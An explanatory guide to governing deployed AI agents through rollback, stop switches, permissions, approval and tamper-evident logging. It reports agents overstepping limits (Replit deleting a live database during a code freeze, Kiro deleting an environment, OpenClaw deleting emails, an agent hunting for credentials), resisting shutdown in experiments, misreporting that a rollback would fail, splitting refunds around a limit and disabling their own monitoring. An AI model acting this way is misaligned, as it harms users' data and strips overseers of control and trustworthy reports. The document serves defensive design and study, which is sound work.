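The weakness of a single budget is that it counts all failures equally. Sending one customer's address to a stranger is much worse than a $2 overpayment, and Google notes that its error-budget calculation doesn't cover incidents such as data leaks. Such incidents need a separate rule that stops the release after one case. The count also has to be accurate. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of good conversations would report about 12,000 false failures a month, more than three times the budget.

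### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring an earlier version of an agent changes only what the agent does next. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from the outside world, which is only partly reversible. After a rollback, a refund agent may also pick up conversations in which the faulty version promised a free replacement. The harness should send those conversations to staff, because the restored version may honour the promise or deny that anyone made it.

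Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for truly undoing an action. Someone must have saved the earlier state, the agent or its user must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. They classified 536 agent tools, of which 203 change something, and labelled 115 of those 203 irreversible.

Those labels are drafts made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI suggestions, and agreed with the draft on only 75. Sufi rated 67 others as harder to undo than the draft did. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but the review gives no reason to think that most such actions are easy to reverse.

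Restoring saved data can cause new damage. In file-editing tests, Waghmare and Sufi found that restoring an earlier copy of a file also erased legitimate changes someone else had made since. Merging the versions preserved changes to separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a decision. If the shop restored Tuesday's order database to remove the agent's mistakes, it would lose Wednesday's orders.

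A rollback can also leave behind notes that the faulty version saved in memory, as Tallam's experiment suggested. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside action to the memory records that justified it, so that a company can list the payments that resulted from a bad note. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any form of rollback.

#### Compensating actions

When the shop can't undo an action, it can take another action to reduce the harm. Database researchers described this approach in 1987 and called it a "saga". A saga divides a long process into small steps and pairs each with a compensating step. If the process fails partway, the software runs the compensating steps for the steps it has completed, usually in reverse order.

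| Mistake | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund paid twice | Ask for the money back | Some customers don't return it |
| Valid claim refused | Pay it and apologise | The customer has already left for another shop |
| Wrong promise emailed | Send a correction | The customer has acted on the promise |
| Order cancelled | Place it again | The last kettle has gone |
| Bad note saved | Delete the note | Other customers received decisions based on it |

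It is safer for a developer to define the compensating action when adding a tool, and for the harness to save details such as the order number and amount each time the tool is used, than for the model to work out how to reverse its own actions. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model may choose the wrong operation or invent the details. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit authorisation for any action that has no compensation.

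Original and compensating actions should both be idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect. The harness can attach a unique number to each refund, and the payment system can ignore any request whose number it has already processed. Gupta and colleagues require every action tool at Nubank to be idempotent, because a model may repeat a call after a time-out or an unclear result.

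### Limiting damage in advance

A limit on each refund doesn't limit the total. With 20,000 conversations a day and a $100 limit per refund, a faulty agent could pay out $2 million in a day without exceeding that limit. The harness also needs limits on the total refunded per day and the number of refunds per minute. If the shop normally refunds $40,000 a day, it might set a daily limit of $60,000, and a separate limit of $600 for a canary with 1% of traffic. When the agent reaches a limit, further refunds go to staff.

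Staged commitment adds a delay between the agent's decision and its final effect. The shop could hold refunds until the next morning, keep emails in an outbox for ten minutes and mark records as deleted for 30 days before erasing them. If staff notice a fault during the delay, they can cancel the action rather than compensate for it. An overnight delay would contain a fault that staff notice in two hours, but not one that takes a canary twelve days to reveal. Holding all refunds would also make honest customers wait, so the shop might hold only those above $50.

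Some systems may be too sensitive for agents to write to, even with these protections. LeadDev's *The architecture gap your AI agent will expose* (2026) recommends letting agents write only where errors are visible, contained and reversible, and keeping financial records under human control. The shop's agent goes beyond what this advice allows when it pays small refunds by itself.

### Stop switches

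On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director at Meta, described trying to stop the OpenClaw agent from deleting the emails in her inbox. She had told it to confirm before acting. In the post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she said she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying the agent stopped only when she killed all the processes on the machine.

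A stop message sent to an agent is just more text for the model to interpret, so a dependable stop has to work outside the model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 100,000 trials in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even with instructions to allow the shutdown. Such experiments are artificial and don't show how often this happens in real use. Perez also describes the opposite failure, in which an agent shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had copied its owner's display name. A stop command should therefore go through a system that checks who sent it.

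The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts them in a safe state. But an agent runs in several places at once, and Perez shows that stopping one part can leave the others working. If the provider stops the model, tool calls already under way may still finish. If the shop blocks one tool, the agent may find another route. Shutting down the harness doesn't cancel a refund waiting in the payment system.

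A working stop switch for the refund agent would set a flag that the harness checks before every tool call, withdraw the agent's password for the payment system and freeze any pending refunds, all at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends options ranging from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it and shutting it down. The shop could start by blocking refunds while the agent continues to answer questions about deliveries.

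A full stop would send an average of more than 800 conversations an hour to staff. If the shop has no plan for handling them, the person on duty may hesitate to press the button. Regular drills would show how long the stop takes, which refunds still go through and how many customers are left waiting.

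## Permissions and approval for changes the agent makes itself

Permissions determine what an agent can do, and they matter most when it can change production directly. Suppose the shop adds a maintenance agent to help its engineers look after the website. If this agent can run commands on the live servers, it can change a price or delete the order records in seconds. Nobody has edited a file, so engineers have no diff to review and no release to delay. Change control therefore has to cover the agent's own actions as well as the edits people make to it.

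### Least privilege, separation of duties and two-person approval

Companies use three long-established rules to limit what any one person can do, which guards against both mistakes and fraud. Under least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its job requires, so someone who edits product photos doesn't get the password to the payment system. Separation of duties splits a risky task between people. For example, the employee who enters a supplier's bank details can't also approve payments to that supplier. Two-person approval requires a second engineer to agree before a change reaches production.

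An agent can bypass all three by accident. An engineer typically starts a coding agent on their own computer while logged in under their own name, so the agent's commands run with the engineer's access.

| Rule | How it normally works | How an agent bypasses it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An engineer has broad access because the job occasionally needs it | The agent has the same access for every task, even correcting a typo |
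| Separation of duties | Developers write changes and operations staff release them | A shared agent collects access from both teams and can do both jobs |
| Two-person approval | Releases need a second engineer, except in emergencies | The agent uses the engineer's emergency access for routine work |

Spare access is also more dangerous when an agent has it, because an agent may use any access that seems to help with the task, while an engineer may go years without using the power to delete a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in version control), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server too. In another, an agent got a login error and began searching files for other credentials.

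### The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage involving its own coding agent, Kiro. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need the second approval normally required for such changes.

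Amazon replied that the cause was user error, namely a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions), and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It said the outage was limited to one of 39 regions and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting.

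A senior AWS employee also told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second incident had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage differ over blame but are consistent about how it happened. The agent had enough access to delete a live environment, and nobody else had to approve the deletion. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done this by hand, but the type of tool still matters. A conventional release script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that step, whereas an agent can choose deletion as a way to fix something else. Amazon's reply leaves open whether the engineer approved the deletion or had switched off Kiro's requests for authorisation.

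AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access. That restores two-person approval whichever tool an engineer uses.

### Why an instruction is not a control

In July 2025, the tech entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change production, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data himself.

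In a conventional code freeze, an administrator can disable releases. Here the agent evidently kept its access during the freeze, because the database carried out its commands.

An instruction in a prompt only makes some outputs less likely. Suppose a model obeys "do not touch the live database" in 99.9% of the situations where it would otherwise have touched it. Over 1,000 such situations, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the agent is denied permission, the database rejects the command even when the model produces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) makes the same distinction when discussing how Summer Yue's instruction to OpenClaw failed to protect her emails.

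Instructions are still useful because they keep the agent from wasting steps on commands that will fail, and they can cover behavior that permissions can't, such as being patient with a customer whose parcel was late.

After the deletion, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the change was "to prevent this categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. Replit also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. Anthropic similarly restricts unattended runs in Claude Code. If no other permission mode is set, the harness denies any tool call that needs approval unless the developer has provided for it, for example with a rule that allows it.

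### Several routes to the same action

Denying a permission blocks only the routes that the denial covers. Suppose the shop blocks the maintenance agent's delete_orders tool but lets it run any Python program. The agent can then write a three-line program that deletes the orders.

Dai and colleagues looked for this problem in their study of 157 open-source agent projects, all with at least 100 stars on GitHub in May 2026. Reviewers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests. They recorded how the agent could act, the safeguards on those actions, the tests, and any situations where the agent might reach something sensitive. They had to support every label with something visible in the project's files.

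In 152 of the projects (97%), the agent had several tools with overlapping powers, such as a file tool, a command line and a browser. Of these projects, 142 (93%) had some form of approval or authorisation control, and 101 (66%) had rules about which actions the agent may take. Sandboxing, which confines the agent's actions to an isolated area so that they can't affect the rest of the computer, appeared in 106 (70%).

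These percentages are easy to overinterpret. A project counts as having a control if the control exists anywhere in its files, even if it guards one route and leaves another open. The approval category includes login checks on a program's interface as well as requests for a person's consent. In 123 of the 157 projects, the reviewers saw a possible way for an action that the agent must confirm in one mode to go unchecked in another, such as an automatic mode. They did not test whether these actions would go unchecked, and they couldn't see safeguards that a company adds when it deploys the agent. They also didn't measure how often two reviewers would assign the same label.

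Few projects test for the failures that these controls are meant to stop. Of the 157 projects, 95 had some security or safety tests, but only 8 tested whether hostile text or other attacks could steer the agent.

Dai and colleagues recommend defining each control by what it protects rather than by the tool that reaches it. For the shop, this means setting the limit in the order database. If the agent's database account lacks permission to delete records, neither the tool nor the Python program can delete them. Developers should also write a test that fails if someone removes the control.

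### Permission for each action

Many agents receive a password or key when they start and can use it for anything it allows. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that each tool call should instead require its own authorization decision. They describe authority as passing from the user to the company that runs the agent, then to the agent, any helper agents it starts, and finally the tool. At each step, that authority should stay the same or shrink.

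This design addresses what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad access uses that access on behalf of someone who isn't entitled to it. The shop's refund agent would have this problem if it could look up orders that don't belong to the logged-in customer. The lookup has to check that both the customer and the agent are allowed to see an order.

For the cracked kettle, authorisation per action could work as follows:

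1. The model requests a refund of $38 on order A173.
2. A separate program checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, that the amount is within the limit and that nobody has refunded it already.
3. The program issues a credential that is valid for one refund of up to $38 on that order and expires after a minute.
4. The payment system checks the credential and pays.

The model never receives a general password for the payment system, and the short-lived credential is useless to anyone who steals it an hour later. The credential's narrow scope matters more than its short life, however, because an agent can still misuse its access before the credential expires. If Kiro had held a broad credential that expired after 15 minutes, it would still have had ample time to delete the environment.

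Each agent should also have its own identity, separate from that of the person using it. The shop can then give the maintenance agent fewer rights than an engineer has, see which of the two made a change, and revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineer.

Giving the agent a separate identity can let an engineer bypass two-person approval. Many code systems stop authors from approving their own changes. But if an engineer asks the agent for a change, the system lists the agent as the author, and the engineer can approve it. The record shows two names, although only one person was involved. The system therefore needs to record who gave the agent its task and require approval from someone else.

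As with refunds, limits on single actions don't limit the total. A maintenance agent may have good reason to look up any single customer, but 50,000 permitted lookups would copy the whole customer list. Surapani and colleagues identify limits on such totals as one of the main unsolved problems. A daily cap on refunds is simple to set, but it is harder to decide how much customer information an agent should be allowed to look up.

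### The March 2026 outages on Amazon's retail site

After an incident, companies often require someone more senior to approve changes. The Financial Times reported that Amazon was planning this in March 2026. Under the reported rule, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon's retail website had suffered four high-severity incidents in a week, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). The Financial Times had seen an internal document that named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version without that phrase.

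Amazon denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten its controls. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site. Business Insider, cited by NDTV, described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews before each change. These reports are compatible with Amazon's denial if the extra reviews apply to all changes, whether or not AI helped make them.

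If Amazon's account is correct, a sign-off rule for AI-written code would have missed the one incident that involved AI, because a person made the mistake. Amazon also said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. Limiting how much of the site one change can affect would reduce the damage from a faulty change, whether a person or an AI made it. If the Financial Times' account is correct, the value of a sign-off depends on how often the senior engineers would spot a fault.

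### How often people catch a bad action

Users approve nearly all of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic first put the acceptance rate at 93%, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts it at 97%. The high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer and someone who rejects 3% at random would both approve 97%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they look more closely at plans, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

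Anthropic measured attention directly by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replacing the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so engineers may reject more dangerous commands on systems they care about.

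Even with a second reviewer, most dangerous commands would get through. If each reviewer independently catches 13.6% of them, the two together catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Each may also look less carefully because the other is checking.

Yan found much better results in a shorter task. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 simulated actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately blocked roughly 60% of these. One likely reason is that bad requests were common, at 7 in 18. Anthropic's testers met only one in a long series of harmless requests, which is closer to real work.

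Another group in Yan's study wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. The share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group who were asked to approve every action. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in the group that wrote rules.

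Reviewers may also become less strict over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. The researchers favour habituation as the explanation, but the agents also received updates during the study, and better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers had no direct measure of code quality to separate the two explanations.

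### Automated reviewers

To reduce approval fatigue, Anthropic uses a second model to review an agent's riskier actions. Claude Code's "auto mode" allows harmless actions, such as reading files, and sends riskier ones to a classifier. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action it should block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

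Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. The testers caught 6 of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 943. In real use, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did.

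This is a company's evaluation of its own product. In an earlier, less favourable test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production themselves.

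### Making approval count

People can review carefully only if they have few requests to review. The share of dangerous actions that approval stops is

share sent to a person × share the person catches

Suppose a shop gets 500 approval requests a day and sends an engineer only the 20 riskiest. If those 20 include 90% of the dangerous requests and the engineer catches 80% of those, approval stops 72% of the dangerous requests. If the engineer has to review all 500, gets tired and catches only 20% of the dangerous ones, approval stops far fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a more detailed model of fatigue and also concludes that asking about more actions can make an agent less safe. The hard part is choosing the 20. The paper's human reviewers agreed only moderately about which of 125 actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52.

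*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The harness first applies rules that deny an action, then rules that allow one, and sends whatever remains to a person. The shop's two agents might have these rules:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Look up the customer's own order | Allow |
| Refund up to $100 | Allow, within the daily limit |
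| Refund over $100 | A member of staff approves |
| Change prices on the live site | An engineer who did not set the task approves |
| Delete order records | Deny |

An approval request must also show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command without its effect. "Run setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever that program contains. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) points out that approval protects only against the effects the request asks about. A request to "refund order A173" should therefore show the clerk the amount, and the harness should ask again if the agent changes the amount after approval.

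Approvals are also poor evidence of what people will want in future. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. They also recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If an engineer refuses to let the agent delete a table, the agent should not try to empty it instead.

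The shop can test its approvals by planting mistakes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers realistic but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a request. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is 67% to 89%. If they catch only 7 of the 50, the agent is in practice acting without approval, and the shop should reduce its permissions accordingly.

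## Logging: what to record, how to protect it and what it can explain

The shop's payment program might log a refund like this:

```
2026-12-03 14:02:11 INFO payments refund order=A173 amount=38.00 status=OK
```

For a conventional program, this log line and the code behind it are usually enough to show why the shop paid. But the refund agent's request depended on the text the model received. An ordinary log doesn't record that text, which customer the agent was acting for, or which version of the agent was running.

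### A record of one refund

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a recorder that saves eight kinds of information about each action: what the model proposed, which rules checked the proposal, who approved it, what actually ran, what changed as a result, what information the agent had used, which code was running, and which other agent, if any, had asked for the action. A similar record for the cracked kettle might look like this:

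| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Run and action | Run 88214, action 4 |
| Agent version | Hash 7c1e, plus the model name that the provider returned |
| Model input | A link to the full text as sent, and its hash |
| Model output | Request to refund $38 on order A173 |
| Authorising user | Customer 5521, logged in at 13:58 |
| Policy applied | Refund rules, version 12: customer's own order, within $100, not already refunded |
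| Approval | Not required |
| Tool call | Refund $38 on order A173, request number 60417 |
| Result | Paid, payment reference 9930 |

The log has to record the exact text the harness sent to the model. A copy of the prompt template would not show, for example, that the input included an old note from the agent's memory.

The log records the model's output and the tool call in separate fields so that an engineer can compare them. If the model requested $38 and the harness paid $83, the fault is in the harness. The approval field contains "not required" because a blank could also mean that the harness failed to record an approval. For a $380 refund, it would contain the clerk's name, the time and the request the clerk saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to that specific action, since anyone can type a name into a text field.

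Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated an attack in which a malicious document misled an agent, then looked for the safety check on the harmful action. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search on the structured fields returned only the relevant one. The team planted the failure, wrote the queries and compared its recorder with plain logging rather than a commercial monitoring product, so the result mainly shows the advantage of fields over free text.

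### Nested traces and a common format

A trace links each action to the rest of the run. Engineers already use traces to follow a request through conventional services. Each operation produces a span, which is a record with a start time, an end time, some details and the identifier of the larger operation it belongs to. The kettle run might produce these spans:

```
invoke_agent refund_agent             6.8 s
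├─ chat                               1.9 s
├─ execute_tool look_up_order         0.1 s
├─ chat                               2.2 s
├─ execute_tool issue_refund          0.9 s
│  └─ call to the payment system      0.8 s
└─ chat                               1.7 s
```

An engineer can quickly see that the three model calls took 5.8 of the 6.8 seconds, and that the payment system took most of the refund time.

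OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines a common format for traces and other monitoring data, so a company can change monitoring products without rewriting its programs. The project is extending this format to generative AI. For example, its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a single model call and names it after the operation and the requested model.

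The format is usable but still changing. According to Greptime (2026), one version replaced the field gen_ai.system with gen_ai.provider.name, and a later one changed how developers should name tool spans. If the shop had an alert that searched for the old field, it would stop finding anything. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved this work to its own repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21. On December 4, *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) noted that everything in the repository still had the status "Development", and advised developers to pin the version of the tracing code they use.

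Support for OpenTelemetry is growing anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic's platform began exporting OpenTelemetry traces in a public beta in October 2026. The shop would still have to add its own policy checks and approvals to such a trace, because those happen in its harness. Connecting each new agent framework also takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), which reports a trial in which agents write much of the tracing code and engineers review it.

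Two details can make a trace misleading. If the harness retries a failed model call and the span covers only the successful attempt, the trace shows one quick call although the customer waited through several. Providers also count tokens differently. Suppose the provider had cached 9,000 of a prompt's 10,000 tokens. Holloran explains that OpenAI would report 10,000 input tokens, while Anthropic would report 1,000 and list the cached ones separately. A dashboard that copied each provider's input count would show the Anthropic call as a tenth of its real size. The OpenTelemetry convention is to record the total, so the harness has to add up Anthropic's numbers before recording them.

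OpenTelemetry leaves out the text of prompts and replies by default. Holloran considers this sensible because prompts contain personal data, can exceed a monitoring product's size limits, and may be easier to access in that product than in the company's own database. But if a shop kept the default, its trace of the kettle run would lack the input that led to the refund. A good compromise is to store the text separately under tighter access rules and put only a link to it in the trace.

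### Debugging, audit and answering the customer

A record that serves engineers well may be of little use to anyone else. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, by Shi and DiFranzo (2026), examines what 63 public documents reveal about agent systems. The documents comprise 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. This is how many described each feature clearly:

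| Feature | Clear in how many of 63 |
|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 |
| Limits on the agent's authority | 17 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo argue that a trace can contain everything needed for debugging and still omit who authorised what. For example, a tool history may show that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient, which policy allowed the message, whether it contained private data or who can retract it.

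The counts describe documents, not deployed systems. Many of the papers were about something else, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail. One person did most of the coding, and no second coder checked whether the labels were consistent. Many documents also mentioned a feature without explaining it. For example, 28 only partially described a way to challenge an action. The study therefore shows which features public descriptions tend to leave vague, but not how many real agents lack them.

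The shop's record has three main uses, and each requires different information:

| Use | Reader | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | An engineer | Full inputs and outputs, errors, timing, agent version |
| Audit | An auditor, or a manager outside the team | Who authorised each action, the policy version, approvals, proof that nobody has altered the record |
| Answering an affected person | A customer or someone else the action touched | What happened, under whose authority, who is responsible and how to get it corrected |

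The person affected by an agent's action isn't always the one who talked to it. Suppose a shop's agent cancels a woman's order because her brother asked it to. She has no conversation to look up and may not know that an agent was involved. The shop could email her a notice with a reference number, the reason for the cancellation and a way to dispute it. It shouldn't send her the whole trace, which contains her brother's messages.

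Shi and DiFranzo recommend producing each reader's version from the same record and giving every version the same action identifier. Otherwise, customer service might write an explanation that doesn't match what the agent did.

### What an audit requires

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, set out what a record must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible conclusion. Their example is a company agent that reads customer records and sends an email. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. The auditor needs a record with five properties:

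| Property | Question for the auditor | Example of a gap at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a refund without the amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the harness blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action comply with the rules? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the person who gave it the task |
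| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Any engineer can edit the log |

A record of blocked attempts can change how an auditor judges an agent's later actions. If the agent requested a $180 refund, was told that the limit is $100, and then made two separate requests for $90, a log of only successful refunds would show two permitted payments and omit the blocked request, which shows that the agent was working around the limit.

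Nian and colleagues point out that checking a rule against a log has three possible outcomes: the action complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. Leaving out one field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, however many events the log contains. If the shop logged 50,000 refunds but not their approvals, an auditor couldn't tell whether staff had approved any of those above $100. The shop should therefore list its rules and the information needed to check each one before choosing its log fields.

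This works for rules that software can check, such as "refunds over $100 need approval". A rule like "do not reveal anything that could identify a customer" requires judgement, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

#### Is ordinary monitoring enough?

Nian and colleagues point out that a dashboard can record every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals and the identity of the person making the request, and leave its records unprotected against editing. Many dashboards have these gaps, but a company can fix them without replacing its tracing tools. It can add most of the missing fields to its existing spans and copy the important ones to a protected log.

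Another possible objection is that logging slows agents down. Nian and colleagues report the delay added by Aegis, a program that checks each tool call against a set of rules before the call runs and writes a signed record of the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were at most 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so customers would not notice the added delay.

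False alarms could be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis stopped all 48 test attacks but wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If the shop handles 20,000 conversations a day with two tool calls each, the same rate would produce 480 false alarms a day. The shop could avoid them by using such a program only to keep records and relying on its own refund rules to block payments.

The evidence is also limited because Nian and colleagues developed all the tools they evaluated and have not fully audited a deployed agent. Aegis records which agent made a call but only part of the chain of people and agents behind it. The paper cites 617 security findings in six open-source projects as evidence that agents are poorly prepared for audits, but these are security weaknesses rather than gaps in logging.

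### Detecting changes to the log

Engineers can use a hash chain to make edits to a log detectable. Each entry includes a hash computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. Systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

A toy version with three-digit hashes shows the principle. It starts with the value 500 and produces each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the refund in dollars and keeping the last three digits.

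| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 | 31 × 500 + 38 = 15,538 | 538 |
| 2 | $83 | 31 × 538 + 83 = 16,761 | 761 |
| 3 | $25 | 31 × 761 + 25 = 23,616 | 616 |

Suppose someone wants to hide an overpayment and changes the refund in entry 2 from $83 to $33. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 711, which doesn't match the stored hash of 761. If they also change the stored hash to 711, the hash in entry 3 no longer matches, because 31 × 711 + 25 is 22,066, which gives 066 instead of 616.

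The culprit can fix that too by changing the last hash to 066, which makes the whole chain consistent again. So the shop has to keep a copy of the latest hash where nobody with access to the log can change it. If it sends the hash to an outside accountant every hour, the accountant will have 616 on file, while the altered log will end in 066. The shop can also use the saved hash to check whether someone has deleted the last entry, which it can't tell from the remaining entries.

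Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this weakness by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A simple hash chain detected the change at nine positions and missed it at the last entry. Detection reached 100% once the recorder also grouped entries into batches of 100 and stored a combined hash for each batch.

They also tested forks, in which someone keeps two versions of a log and shows each to different people. Each version is consistent on its own, so the recorder detected forks only when it had published the batch hashes. It published them on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 entries, which is about how many the shop would log in a day at five entries per conversation.

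Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, so most companies don't need a blockchain. Publishing the hashes is worthwhile when two companies may have a dispute and have not agreed in advance on a third party to trust.

#### Events that never reach the log

A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the harness pays a refund and crashes before writing the entry, the chain remains consistent. The chain also protects true and false entries equally. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry.

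The shop can find many missing entries by comparing the log with the payment system's records. If the payment system lists 812 refunds for the day and the agent's log lists 811, someone should look for the missing entry. The harness can also write one entry before each refund and another after it. A first entry without a second then shows that something interrupted the refund.

A little information can be recovered without a log. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. However, developers have to build in the signal beforehand, and it can't show whether an action followed the rules.

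### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent shouldn't be able to edit, delete or switch off its own log.

The refund agent is easy to isolate because it can only look up orders, issue refunds and pass cases to staff. The shop's maintenance agent is harder to isolate because it runs commands on the live servers, so it could delete log files there while freeing up disk space, or stop the program that collects them. The shop should send each entry to a separate server immediately and give the agent no access to that server beyond adding new entries. An alarm should go off if entries stop arriving while the agent is still working.

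These measures protect existing entries better than future ones. Once an attacker controls the machine that writes the log, new entries may be false when they are written. Independent records from other systems, such as the payment system, are then the best evidence.

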